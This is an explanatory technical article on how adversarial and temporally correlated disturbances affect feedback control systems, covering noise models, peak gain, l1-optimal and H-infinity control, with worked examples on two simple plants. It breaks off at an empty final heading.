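# Temporally correlated adversarial disturbances in control

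## Disturbances, feedback and what "the same size" means

Control engineering is the design of devices that keep a physical system in a desired state, such as a house at 20 degrees, a ship on its heading or a power grid at its proper frequency. Every such system is subject to disturbances, which are inputs the device does not choose, such as a cold night, a wave or a sudden electrical load. Much of control theory treats disturbances as random noise, in which each push is independent of the one before. Another approach is to assume an opponent who chooses the pushes to do as much harm as possible. In a temporally correlated adversarial disturbance, the opponent's successive pushes are related, either because the opponent coordinates them or because physics keeps them from changing abruptly. How much worse this is than noise "of the same size" depends on the system, the limits on the opponent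 and how "the same size" is defined.

### The feedback loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant. Sensors measure it, actuators act on it, and a controller turns the sensor signals into actuator signals by a fixed rule, the control law, in the terms of the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems*. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns the rule by trial and error, the usual word is policy. The plant's state is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, settles what the plant does next. In discrete time steps,

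x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

where x is the state, u the controller's action and w the disturbance.

A drone holding its position in wind is an everyday case. *Onboard Wind-Preview Model Predictive Control Using Pitot-Static Sensing for Multirotor UAVs* (Meere, Wisse and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of a four-rotor drone with nine numbers, three each for position, velocity and orientation. The controller sets the total thrust and three rates of rotation. The wind affects the drone through drag, a force that grows with the square of the air's speed relative to the drone.

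FBSwiki's *Introduction* defines feedback as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems that influence each other. Wind moves the drone, the sensors detect the movement, the controller tilts the drone against the wind, and the tilt changes the next measurement. The correction comes late because the drone has to move before there is anything to correct. Meere and colleagues measured the effect of this delay by quickly pulling a sheet away from an industrial fan, so that a gust of about 4 metres per second hit a hovering drone. Under PX4, a widely used autopilot, the root-mean-square position error (the square root of the average squared error) was 14.4 centimetres. The error fell to 12.0 centimetres with a controller that plans ahead but has no wind measurement, and to 4.8 centimetres when the same controller used an airspeed sensor on a boom to measure the gust before it reached the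 drone.

At a minimum, a designer needs a feedback loop to be stable, which FBSwiki explains as "bounded disturbances give bounded errors". This doesn't specify how large the errors get, and two disturbances within the same bound can produce very different ones. Feedback can also make a stable plant unstable if used badly, and it carries sensor noise into the plant, so a disturbance can be a false sensor reading as well as a physical force.

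### Noise, correlation and malice

Independent noise is a disturbance drawn at each step from the same distribution, regardless of earlier draws. The literature calls it "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. According to *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019), this is the standard assumption of classical control theory. It makes the mathematics tractable, but it describes weather poorly.

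Autocorrelation measures how strongly a disturbance is correlated with itself over time. For a disturbance that averages zero, the autocorrelation at lag k is the average of w(t) · w(t+k) divided by the average of w(t)², so it equals 1 at k = 0. For independent noise it is zero at every other lag. An example is a disturbance that pushes by +1 or −1 according to a fair coin flip at every step. Suppose a second disturbance also pushes by +1 or −1, but repeats its previous push with probability 0.95 and reverses it otherwise. Its autocorrelation at lag k is 0.9 to the power k, and it pushes in the same direction for twenty steps at a stretch on average. Both disturbances take each value half the time, so a histogram of the pushes can't distinguish them.

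Wind, like the sticky coin, tends to persist from one moment to the next. The drone controller of Meere and colleagues relies on this. It plans one second ahead, but at 4 metres per second a one-metre boom gives only a quarter of a second's warning, so for the rest of the plan the controller assumes that the last measured wind will persist. That assumption would be useless if the wind were independent from step to step. Simulation tools also include this persistence. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) tests its controllers in gusts that vary continuously in time and direction, generated by the Dryden turbulence model, a standard in aeronautics.

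A disturbance can be correlated over time without being malicious. A gust may push a drone for several seconds, but it does not push harder because the drone is close to a wall. In *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Nylöf, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) list power networks, navigation systems and air traffic management among the places where correlated disturbances arise, and in all three the ordinary causes are not deliberate. Engineers often model such a disturbance by passing independent noise through a filter, an auxiliary linear system whose output varies more smoothly than its input. This method is convenient, but Nylöf and colleagues point out that it covers only the correlations that a linear system can generate. They add that the correlations are hard to estimate from data, and that a single outlier can spoil the estimate.

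An adversary, by contrast, is a rule for choosing the disturbance that makes the controller's cost as large as possible. It sometimes represents a real attacker, but more often it is a proof device. Nylöf and colleagues call theirs "Nature" and let it choose the disturbance after the designer has committed to a control policy. If the controller can cope with the worst disturbance in a set, it can cope with all the others, so the designer doesn't need to know which one will occur. But a controller designed for the worst case is cautious and may perform worse under ordinary disturbances. If the set includes disturbances that could never happen, any performance given up to guard against them is wasted.

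The harm an adversary can do depends on what it knows. One that knows nothing about the plant or the controller can only choose a sequence of pushes in advance, and does serious harm only by luck. One that sees the current state can push the drone in the direction it is already drifting. One that knows the full policy and the plant's equations can predict how the controller will respond to each push and plan many steps ahead. If nothing else in the loop is random, it can simulate the entire flight beforehand, so observing the state during the flight gives it no new information.

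Researchers who test controllers tend to let the adversary adapt to the controller. *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (2020) takes a controller as given and constructs disturbances that adapt during the run to maximise its total cost. In *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) freeze each finished policy and train an adversary against it from scratch. That is a fair way to look for weaknesses, although there may be a stronger attack than the one found in training.

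Theorists of online non-stochastic control, where the controller keeps adjusting itself while an adversary sets the disturbances, usually state their guarantees in terms of regret, which is the extra cost the controller incurs compared with the best of a set of benchmarks, chosen in hindsight. *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) proves that its controller's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. Its benchmarks are the steady states that a simple fixed control law could reach. A bound on regret does not limit the damage to the plant, because a disturbance that also ruins the benchmarks can do great harm while leaving regret low.

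### Amplitude, power and energy

The claim that an adversary does more harm than noise "of the same size" has no definite meaning until we specify how to measure size. Three measures are common. The amplitude of a disturbance is its largest single push, the maximum of |w(t)|. Its energy is the sum of w(t)² over the whole run, and its average power is that sum divided by the number of steps. An amplitude bound suits the rounding error of a digital sensor, which can never exceed half a division of the sensor's scale. Average power suits problems such as a motor slowly heating up, and energy suits a shock that strikes and dies away.

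Two disturbances can be the same size by one measure and very different by another. Over 100 steps, one push of 10 followed by 99 steps with no disturbance has energy 100 and average power 1. A steady push of 1 has the same energy and average power but a tenth of the amplitude. An adversary with an energy budget of 100 can use either. An amplitude bound of 1 rules out the push of 10 but allows a push of 1 at every step forever, which would exceed any finite energy budget.

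A poorly chosen measure of size can decide the comparison between noise and an adversary regardless of the plant. Suppose the noise is uniformly distributed between −1 and +1 and the adversary has an amplitude bound of 1. Their peak amplitudes are equal, but the noise has an average power of one third, while an adversary that always pushes at the bound has a power of 1. The adversary's root-mean-square amplitude is therefore about 1.7 times as large, and some of its extra damage would come from that, whatever its timing.

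The Gaussian noise of classical control theory has no maximum amplitude, so large values are rare but always possible. At 30 steps a second, the rate of the controller used by Meere and colleagues, independent Gaussian noise exceeds three standard deviations about once every twelve seconds and five standard deviations about once every sixteen hours.

Designers get round this by truncating the distribution. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) explains that they do so because unbounded disturbances do not usually occur. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) describes the method for a lander. The designer chooses a region that contains the Gaussian disturbance with probability p, then builds a controller that can withstand every disturbance in that region. The state at a given step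 will then be where it should be with probability at least p. The guarantee weakens over a long run. If p is 0.99, the chance that a hundred independent draws all stay inside the region is only 37 percent.

The designer's choice of p also sets the adversary's strength, which complicates comparing random disturbances with adversarial ones. For a single Gaussian variable, a 95 percent region ends at about 2 standard deviations and a 99.7 percent region at about 3, so moving from the first to the second makes the adversary about 50 percent stronger without changing the noise. Any ratio of "worst case" to "random" calculated this way therefore depends partly on the choice of p.

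The coin-flip noise avoids these problems because it pushes by exactly +1 or −1 at every step. It therefore has the same amplitude, average power and energy over any number of steps as an adversary that always pushes at a bound of 1. The two differ only in the order of the signs, so any extra damage the adversary does comes from that order.

The damage a disturbance does also needs a measure. Meere and colleagues have in mind drones that take X-ray images of equipment from close by. Movement during the exposure blurs the image, so the typical error matters most for image quality, while the risk of collision depends on the largest excursion. An adversary may look only moderately worse than noise by one measure and far worse by the other.

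### Three disturbances and two plants

The comparisons from here on use three disturbances, all with amplitude fixed at 1. Independent noise is +1 or −1 at each step, decided by a fair coin flip. The free adversary may choose any push between −1 and +1 at each step, regardless of its earlier choices. This is the usual adversary in online control theory; *Adaptive Online Non-stochastic Control* (2023), for example, allows arbitrary disturbances up to a fixed bound. The rate-limited adversary has the same bound, plus a limit on how much its push can change from one step to the next.

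Liang and colleagues introduced the rate limit into robust reinforcement learning, calling it temporal coupling, because the free adversary can produce absurd disturbances, such as a strong wind that blows to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. In most of their experiments, the largest permitted change per step was a fifth of the amplitude bound, so a full reversal from +1 to −1 takes ten steps. A limit of twice the bound or more has no effect, since two pushes between −1 and +1 can't differ by more than 2.

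The free adversary can use every sequence available to the rate-limited adversary, so its best attack does at least as much damage. Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit can still strengthen an attack in practice by narrowing the search for a good one, but this does not change the ranking of the best attacks. The rate-limited adversary is not guaranteed to do more damage than the coin-flip noise, because the noise reverses fully about every other step, which the rate-limited adversary cannot do.

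Two small plants are enough to show how much turns on this. The slow plant is

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t),

and the oscillating plant is

x(t+1) = −0.9025 x(t−1) + w(t).

Neither the slow plant nor the oscillating plant has a separate control input, because the equations for each already include the controller. The slow plant comes from the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), in which an error would persist without control. The control law u(t) = −0.1 x(t) removes a tenth of the error at each step. The oscillating plant behaves like a weight on a spring with little friction, and its state consists of the current value and the previous one.

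A plant's impulse response is its output over time after a single push of 1, starting from rest:

| Steps after the push | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow plant | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Oscillating plant | 1 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.74 | 0 | 0.66 |

The slow plant moves in the direction of the push, then drifts back toward zero without crossing it, losing a tenth of the remaining error at each step. The oscillating plant swings through zero and back every four steps, and each swing is about a tenth smaller than the one before. A second push in the same direction two steps after the first almost cancels the first push's effect, while a push in the opposite direction adds to it. To keep the swing growing, an adversary therefore has to reverse its push every two steps, but under the rate limit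 most common in the experiments of Liang and colleagues, a full reversal takes ten steps.

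## How coordinated pushes add up in a system with memory

The simplest plant with a memory is the integrator, x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t). Each push w(t) moves the state, which does not return on its own. A water tank behaves this way if w is the inflow minus the outflow. Starting from zero, 100 pushes of +1 bring the state to 100. If a fair coin flip instead makes each push +1 or −1, the state after 100 pushes averages zero. The variances of independent pushes add, so its standard deviation is √100 = 10, and about 96 percent of such runs end within 20 of zero. The state reaches 100 only if every flip gives +1, and the odds against that are about 10^30 to 1.

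A constant push moves the state in proportion to the number of steps, while noise moves it in proportion to the square root, so the gap widens over longer runs. After 10,000 steps, the constant push has moved the state by 10,000, while the displacement from noise has a standard deviation of 100. A plant with a working controller does not drift like this, because feedback gradually removes the effect of each push. How much more coordinated pushes can still move the state than random ones depends on how long the effect of each push lasts and what sign it has.

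### Past pushes and their weights

The slow plant and the oscillating plant are linear, which means that their response to several pushes is the sum of their responses to each push alone. Starting from rest, the slow plant goes through the states

x(1) = w(0)

x(2) = 0.9 w(0) + w(1)

x(3) = 0.81 w(0) + 0.9 w(1) + w(2)

The weights are the plant's impulse response, with the most recent push getting the weight h(1), the one before it h(2), and so on. For any linear plant that starts from rest,

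x(t) = h(1) w(t−1) + h(2) w(t−2) + … + h(t) w(0).

Suppose the pushes are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, like coin flips scored +1 or −1. The term h(k) w(t−k) then has variance h(k)², and the variances add, so the standard deviation of the state is the square root of the sum of the squares of h. If the pushes are correlated, each pair also adds twice the product of their weights and their correlation to the variance. These extra terms can be positive or negative, so correlation can make the state vary more or less than it would under independent noise.

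If an adversary's pushes have an amplitude of at most 1, each push adds at most |h(k)| to the state, where h(k) is the push's weight in the impulse response h. The state therefore can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of h. The adversary reaches that sum by pushing +1 where h(k) is positive and −1 where it is negative. Over an unlimited run, the sum is the plant's worst-case peak gain, also called the l1 norm of the impulse response. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (Balakrishnan and Boyd, 1992) defines this gain as the largest output peak that inputs with a peak of at most 1 can produce.

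The textbook proof by Boyd and Barratt (1991), in *Norms of Signals*, uses the same trick in continuous time, feeding the plant the signs of its impulse response in reverse order. They also point out that the peak gain equals the total variation of the step response, which is the sum of all its rises and falls under a constant push. An engineer can therefore find the worst case from a harmless test. Under a constant push of 1, the oscillating plant never goes above 1. It rises by 1, falls by 0.90, rises by 0.81, and so on. These movements add up to 10.26, which is how far a better-timed disturbance could drive it.

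The ratio of the worst case to the standard deviation under noise is at least 1, and if N past pushes still affect the plant, it is at most the square root of N. The integrator reaches this upper limit because it weights all past pushes equally. If each push affects the plant for only one step, the ratio is 1 and the adversary gains nothing by coordinating the pushes.

### The slow plant and the oscillating plant

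For the slow plant, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. They sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a constant push of 1 drives the plant toward 10. Their squares sum to 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so random pushes of +1 or −1, chosen by coin flip, give a standard deviation of √5.26 = 2.29, even though they have the same amplitude, power and energy as the constant push. The ratio between the two results is 4.4, which an integrator would reach after 19 steps.

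A constant push does most of its damage quickly. Starting from rest, it takes the slow plant to 8.91 after 21 steps and 9.02 after 22. Coin flips can pass +9 within those 22 steps only if every flip comes up +1, because changing even the oldest flip, which has the least effect, would leave the state at 8.80. The chance of this is 1 in 2^22, about 1 in 4 million, or twice that if passing −9 also counts. In a longer run, coin flips have more chances to pass 9. If earlier flips have already brought the state to 5, 16 more pushes of +1 will take it past 9, and the chance of getting those 16 in a row is 1 in 65,536.

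The absolute values of the oscillating plant's weights sum to 1/(1 − 0.9025) = 10.26, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 2.32. Both values are almost the same as the slow plant's. But under a constant push, the worst disturbance for the slow plant, the oscillating plant soon settles at 0.53, because pushes two steps apart nearly cancel. To reach 10.26, an adversary has to push twice in one direction and then twice in the other, repeating this four-step cycle.

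| Disturbance (amplitude 1) | Slow plant | Oscillating plant |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips (standard deviation) | 2.29 | 2.32 |
| Constant push | 10 | 0.53 |
| Push that reverses at every step | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Two pushes up, two pushes down | 1.05 | 10.26 |

The last three rows give the largest distance from zero after the effects of the start have died away. All three disturbances are perfectly predictable. Their effect is over four times that of coin flips in two of the six cases and less than half in the other four, depending only on how their timing fits the plant. Correlation increases the effect when it matches the signs of the impulse response, and can reduce it otherwise. For example, a push that reverses at every step disturbs the slow plant less than random noise does.

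The free adversary doesn't have to plan its pushes in advance. On the slow plant, it only needs to push in the direction of the current error at each step. On the oscillating plant, it pushes against the plant's value from one step earlier, which produces the cycle of four. No constraint ties each push to the previous one, but the pushes are still as strongly correlated as possible because each depends on a state that earlier pushes have shaped.

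For plants with many state variables, engineers compute the peak gain numerically. Adding up the first N weights always underestimates it. For the slow plant, the sum of 22 terms falls 0.98 short of the true value of 10, and the sum of 44 terms falls 0.10 short. Balakrishnan and Boyd give upper and lower bounds on the remainder that get closer together as N grows, so the engineer knows when to stop.

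The computed worst case is sensitive to errors in the model. If the slow plant's true factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the worst case doubles to 20, while the standard deviation under noise rises only from 2.29 to 3.20. The same paper gives bounds on the peak gain when parts of the plant are uncertain within known limits. With enough uncertainty the gain becomes infinite, as it would here if the factor might be 1.

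### Noise that persists

Between coin flips and an adversary lies noise with some persistence, like the sticky coin that repeats its previous push with probability 0.95. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and its correlation over k steps is r to the power k, so that r is the correlation between neighbouring steps. It acts on the plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t), where a lies between −1 and 1. In the long run the variance of the state settles at a value V. Squaring both sides of the plant's equation and averaging gives

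V = a²V + 2aC + 1,

where C is the average of x(t) · w(t). The state at time t contains w(t−1) with weight 1, w(t−2) with weight a, and so on, so C = r + ar² + a²r³ + … = r/(1 − ar). Solving for V gives

V = (1 + ar) / ((1 − a²)(1 − ar)).

With r = 0, this is the result for independent noise. For the slow plant, a = 0.9, the standard deviation is 7.08 at r = 0.9 and 9.56 at r = 0.99. It approaches 10 as r approaches 1, where the noise becomes a constant push of random sign. At r = −0.9, where the noise usually changes sign from one step to the next, the standard deviation is 0.74.

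The sticky coin has r = 0.9, which puts its effect more than halfway from independent noise to the worst case, even without an adversary. Correlation affects the odds of rare events even more. The chance that the sticky coin takes the slow plant from rest past +9 within 22 steps is 0.5 × 0.95²¹, or about 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 4 million for the fair coin.

On the oscillating plant, the sticky coin produces a smaller standard deviation than the fair one, 0.92 against 2.32. A coin that usually reverses, with r = −0.9, also gives 0.92, because only pushes an even number of steps apart interact in this plant, and their correlation is positive for both coins. Noise that reverses its push from two steps earlier with probability 0.95 is more dangerous, raising the standard deviation to 7.21. If its first two pushes are independent, neighbouring pushes stay independent throughout, so a test for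 correlation between consecutive steps would not detect the pattern.

### Chains of plants

Many real plants consist of several slow stages in a row, such as a heater that warms a tank that warms a room. Polyak, Shcherbakov and Smirnov (2018), in *Peak Effects in Stable Linear Difference Equations*, studied the case in which all the stages fade at the same rate, so the equation for the output has n real roots, all equal to a number ρ between 0 and 1. They proved that if the disturbance can't exceed ε at any step, the worst sequence is ε at every step, and its contribution to the output stays below ε/(1 − ρ)^n and approaches that limit. The proof uses the fact that the weights are all positive, so a disturbance that matches their signs never changes direction.

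The limit grows fast with the number of stages. For stages like the slow plant, with ρ = 0.9, the formula and the corresponding sums of squares give:

| Stages | Constant push of 1 | Independent noise (standard deviation) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.29 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 100 | 16.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 141 | 7.1 |

Each added stage smooths the disturbance and lengthens the plant's memory, which increases the effect of a steady push more than that of noise. But most of the growth in the table also occurs for noise, so a long chain is sensitive to disturbances of any kind.

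Starting values can also make the output large. Polyak and colleagues found that with four roots at 0.75 and no disturbance, starting values of −1, 1, −1 and 1 send the output to 78 at step 12 before it dies away. A constant push of 1 would contribute up to 256, and that contribution doesn't die away. Both effects occur in equations that are stable by the usual definition. Polyak and colleagues add that for other kinds of roots, such as complex ones, the worst disturbance may change sign. The oscillating plant, with roots at ±0.95i, is such a case.

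### Worst-case bounds as a substitute for statistics

Designers who truncate random noise sometimes assume the worst noise sequence within the truncation bound, because the worst case is easy to compute. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) compares this method with a direct statistical bound and finds the worst-case method much more conservative when the plant's contraction factor is close to 1. The contraction factor is the most by which the distance between two states can be multiplied in one step.

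Suppose the slow plant, with a factor of 0.9, is subject to independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the designer wants a bound that contains the state at step 100 with 99 percent probability. The state has a standard deviation of 2.29, so it lies within 5.9 of zero with that probability. The worst-case method starts with a bound that contains all 100 noise draws with 99 percent probability, which is about 3.9, and multiplies it by the peak gain of 10 to get 39, or 6.6 times the true figure. The larger bound would be appropriate if the disturbance might be coordinated. If the noise is known to be independent, the larger bound guards against sequences that will practically never occur.

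The opposite mistake is to trust a gain measured by averages. Boyd and Barratt describe a filter circuit whose amplifier can overload on an input within the permitted range, even though the output's root-mean-square (RMS) value never exceeds the input's. The circuit's peak gain is about 1.47. Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, distinguish peak gain from RMS gain for this reason. The RMS gain still limits the peak gain, however. Boyd and Doyle (1987), in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems*, proved that in a plant with n state variables the peak gain is at most 2n + 1 times the largest gain at any single frequency.

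### Bulgakov's problem

The question of how far bounded pushes can drive a plant is older than most of robust control. In 1946 the Soviet scientist B. V. Bulgakov published a paper on the accumulation of disturbances in linear oscillating systems. According to *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026), he asked for the largest deviation at the end of a run when the input is bounded at each step. Because there was no opposing controller to choose, this was a maximisation rather than a game. Soviet researchers widely studied the problem, still called "Bulgakov's problem", but most Western engineers ignored it or didn't know of it.

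*On Computing the Worst-Case Norm of Convolution Systems* (Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai, 2005) traces a separate line of related work in the West back to Birch and Jackson, who constructed worst-case inputs for second-order systems in 1959. The inputs in this work are limited in both amplitude and rate of change. Without the rate limit, the worst-case peak output is the amplitude bound times the l1 norm of the system's impulse response.

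Bulgakov's problem becomes harder when the damage depends on several state variables at once. With a single output, the signs of the impulse response determine the worst disturbance. To maximize the length of the state vector, the adversary must also choose which direction to drive it. Bugrov (2011), in *Bulgakov problem of the accumulation of perturbations*, proposed a rule for this choice that depends on time and the current state, and gave conditions under which the rule is optimal. Zhermolenko (2012), in *On maximal deviation of linear system*, gave an analytical solution in which the worst disturbance switches between its two extreme values like a relay, and derived the function that determines when it switches.

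Tkachenko, Balandin and Ryabikova (2025), in *The problems of the worst-case disturbances acting on multi-mass elastic system*, derived worst-case disturbances for chains of masses joined by springs and dampers on a movable base. They compared limits on amplitude, energy and impulse, where impulse is the total absolute size of the pushes over the run. The choice of limit greatly affects how far an adversary can move the state. In the slow plant, an adversary with an impulse limit of 1 does best by using it all in one push, which moves the state by 1. If the limit of 1 applies to amplitude instead, the adversary can push forever and the state reaches 10.

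### Designing for the worst peak

In the early 1960s, researchers began to study the problem as a game in which a designer chooses the controller and an adversary chooses the disturbance. Stikhin studied disturbances bounded at each step, while Gadzhiev studied disturbances with a single bound over the whole run. Mannini and Rawlings report that the work stalled after a burst of activity in both East and West, because the standard mathematical tools did not yield a complete solution even for linear plants.

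Disturbances bounded at each step returned to Western control theory with Vidyasagar (1986), in *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, which looked for the controller that minimises the largest output they can cause. Vidyasagar passed an arbitrary input of amplitude 1 through a stable filter before it reached the plant, so a designer could build some smoothness into the disturbance. Dahleh and Pearson (1986), in *l1-Optimal Feedback Controllers for Discrete-Time Systems*, solved the problem for plants with one input and one output. They found the smallest achievable peak gain by linear programming, then solved a set of linear equations to get the controller. Dahleh and Pearson (1987), in *l1-optimal feedback controllers for MIMO discrete-time systems*, extended the method to plants with several inputs and outputs. The approach became known as l1-optimal control.

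A later formulation in *System Level Synthesis* (2019) shows clearly why linear programming works. The designer searches over the closed loop's impulse responses, for both the state and the control action, rather than over controllers. The plant's equation relates these responses linearly. The peak gain is a sum of absolute values, and a linear program can handle each absolute value |h| by minimising a number s under the constraints h ≤ s and −h ≤ s.

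In the system behind the slow plant, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the control law u(t) = −k x(t) with 0 < k ≤ 1 gives a peak gain of 1/k. The gain is smallest at k = 1, where the controller cancels the whole error at every step and leaves no memory for an adversary to exploit. A stronger controller needs no more peak effort against an adversary, because any controller must eventually balance a constant push, which makes the worst-case control action 1 for every k.

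Under independent noise, raising the feedback gain k from 0.1 to 1 reduces the standard deviation of the state from 2.29 to 1 but increases that of the control action from 0.23 to 1. If a designer expects independent noise and weights squared control 90 times as heavily as squared error, k = 0.1 is exactly optimal. The slow plant is therefore weak against a constant push because it was sensibly designed for independent noise.

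An l1-optimal controller can be much more complicated than the plant it controls, so researchers have looked for simpler methods. Nazin, Polyak and Topunov (2007), in *Rejection of bounded exogenous disturbances by the method of invariant ellipsoids*, look for an ellipsoid that the state, once inside, can never leave under any disturbance within the bound. Computers can find such ellipsoids efficiently, but an ellipsoid may fit the set of reachable states poorly. Bounded pushes can drive the present and previous values of the oscillating plant independently to anything between −10.26 and 10.26, so the reachable states fill a square. The smallest ellipse around that square is a circle of radius 14.5, which overstates the worst deviation by 41 percent.

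Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, return to the game with a bound at each step but measure damage by squared costs instead of peaks. Earlier solutions held only for a plant starting at zero, but theirs gives the best control action from any state. The resulting policy is nonlinear even though the plant is linear. Applying it requires the controller to solve a convex optimisation problem at every step.

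They prefer a bound at each step to a single budget partly because a budget makes each push depend on how much of it the adversary has already used. They argue that real disturbances are not chosen based on earlier ones or coordinated to use up a budget. A bound at each step removes the dependence on past use but still allows coordination, since the worst sequence for the slow plant pushes the same way at every step.

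## The worst disturbance of limited energy

An adversary with limited energy can't push at the same strength forever, as one with an amplitude bound can, so it must choose how to spread its energy over time. Control engineers usually analyse this problem in the frequency domain.

### Gain at each frequency

The output of a linear plant is a weighted sum of past pushes. If the pushes follow a sine wave, the output is a sum of delayed and rescaled copies of that wave, which is another sine wave with the same period. The ratio of the output wave's size to the input wave's size is the plant's gain at that frequency. For an impulse response h(1), h(2), … and a frequency of ω radians per step, the gain is

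G(ω) = |h(1)e^(−iω) + h(2)e^(−2iω) + …|.

This sum is 1/|e^(iω) − 0.9| for the slow plant and 1/|e^(iω) + 0.9025e^(−iω)| for the oscillating plant.

| Period of the disturbance | Slow plant | Oscillating plant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 0.53 |
| 20 steps | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| 8 steps | 1.36 | 0.74 |
| 4 steps | 0.74 | 10.26 |
| 2 steps | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Independent noise, or white noise, has the same average power at every frequency, and most of that power falls at frequencies where these plants barely respond. The slow plant's gain exceeds 7 only for periods longer than about 60 steps. That band contains 3 percent of the noise's power, but an adversary can put nearly all its energy there.

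The H2 and H-infinity norms summarise the difference, and *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulas for both. The H2 norm is the square root of the average of G(ω)² over all frequencies. It equals the square root of the sum of the squares of h, so it is the standard deviation of the output under independent noise of variance 1. The H-infinity norm is the largest value of G(ω). The slow plant has an H2 norm of 2.29 and an H-infinity norm of 10, and the oscillating plant has 2.32 and 10.26. The H-infinity norm never exceeds the peak gain under an amplitude bound. The two are equal here because a single-frequency wave can match the signs of each impulse response, but in other plants the H-infinity norm can be smaller.

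The square of the H-infinity norm is the upper limit on the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. For the slow plant this limit is 100, so a disturbance with energy 100 can produce output energy of at most 10,000. A single push of 10 has this disturbance energy and produces output energy of 526. A hundred coin-flip pushes of +1 or −1 also produce 526 on average, because the output energies of independent pushes add on average. A hundred pushes of +1 produce 9,053, and 10,000 pushes of 0.1 produce 9,991. The worst use of limited energy on this plant is a faint push that lasts a very long time. If the largest excursion matters more than output energy, the single push is worse, because it moves the state to 10 at once, while the faint push never moves it beyond 1.

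### The controller for independent noise

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is the standard design for independent Gaussian noise. It minimises the long-run average of a weighted sum of the squared state and the squared control action. Doyle and co-authors recalled in 1989 that researchers had studied H2 control heavily in the 1960s under the name LQG. An LQG controller has two parts, which the engineer can design separately. A Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and a feedback law multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. If the sensors measure the whole state exactly, the controller needs only the feedback law and is called a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR).

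The slow plant's control law, u = −0.1x, is the LQR design for the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with a cost of x² + 90u² per step. Its average cost is 10 under independent noise of variance 1 and 190 under a constant push of 1, which has the same power.

### A game with a price on energy

H-infinity control treats the disturbance as the choice of an adversary rather than as random noise. The controller and adversary play a zero-sum game in which the controller minimises, and the adversary maximises, the total cost of state and control minus γ² times the disturbance energy. The game penalises the disturbance's energy but sets no limit on its amplitude or rate of change.

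The scalar system above is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that the game continues forever and that its value from state x is px², for some number p still to be found. Then

px² = min over u, max over w of [x² + 90u² − γ²w² + p(x + u + w)²].

The controller moves first at each step, and the adversary sees u before choosing w. The adversary's best reply is

w = p(x + u)/(γ² − p),

provided that p is below γ². Otherwise a larger push always gains more than it costs, and the maximum is infinite. With this reply, the last two terms of the cost become m(x + u)², where m = pγ²/(γ² − p). The controller's best choice is then u = −kx with k = m/(90 + m). Substituting this back gives p = 1 + 90m/(90 + m), or

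p² − p = 90γ²/(γ² − 90).

This is the scalar form of a Riccati equation, which fixes the cost coefficient p by requiring it to be the same before and after a step. For plants with several state variables, a matrix P replaces p.

As the penalty γ² grows very large, the adversary's disturbance shrinks to zero, p falls to 10 and k returns to the LQR value of 0.1. As γ² falls, the controller must act more strongly. The smallest feasible γ² is 91, where p reaches γ² and k reaches 1. Below 91, the adversary can raise the total without limit, whatever the controller does. The table shows the average cost per step of each design when the disturbance has power 1.

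| Price γ² | Feedback gain k | Cost under independent noise | Cost under a constant push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.10 | 10.0 | 190 |
| 190 | 0.14 | 10.6 | 141 |
| 120 | 0.21 | 13.0 | 114 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 19.5 | 99 |
| 92 | 0.71 | 50.6 | 92 |
| 91 (limit) | 1.00 | 91 | 91 |

At the limit, the controller cancels the whole error at every step and the cost is the same at all frequencies, so the adversary gains nothing from timing. But the cost under ordinary noise is nine times that of the LQR design. A price of 120 seems like a better compromise, since it reduces the cost of a constant push by 40 percent and raises the cost of noise by 30 percent. Most of the remaining worst-case cost is unavoidable, because balancing the constant push adds 90 to the cost under any controller.

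The order of moves within a step doesn't change the outcome here. When p is below γ², the cost curves upward in u and downward in w, so the game has a saddle point at which neither side gains from knowing the other's move. Without this curvature, a saddle point isn't guaranteed. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), which applies H-infinity control to reinforcement learning, distinguishes a game with alternating moves from one with simultaneous moves. It focuses on the simultaneous game and looks for a saddle point, if one exists.

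### A memoryless adversary with correlated pushes

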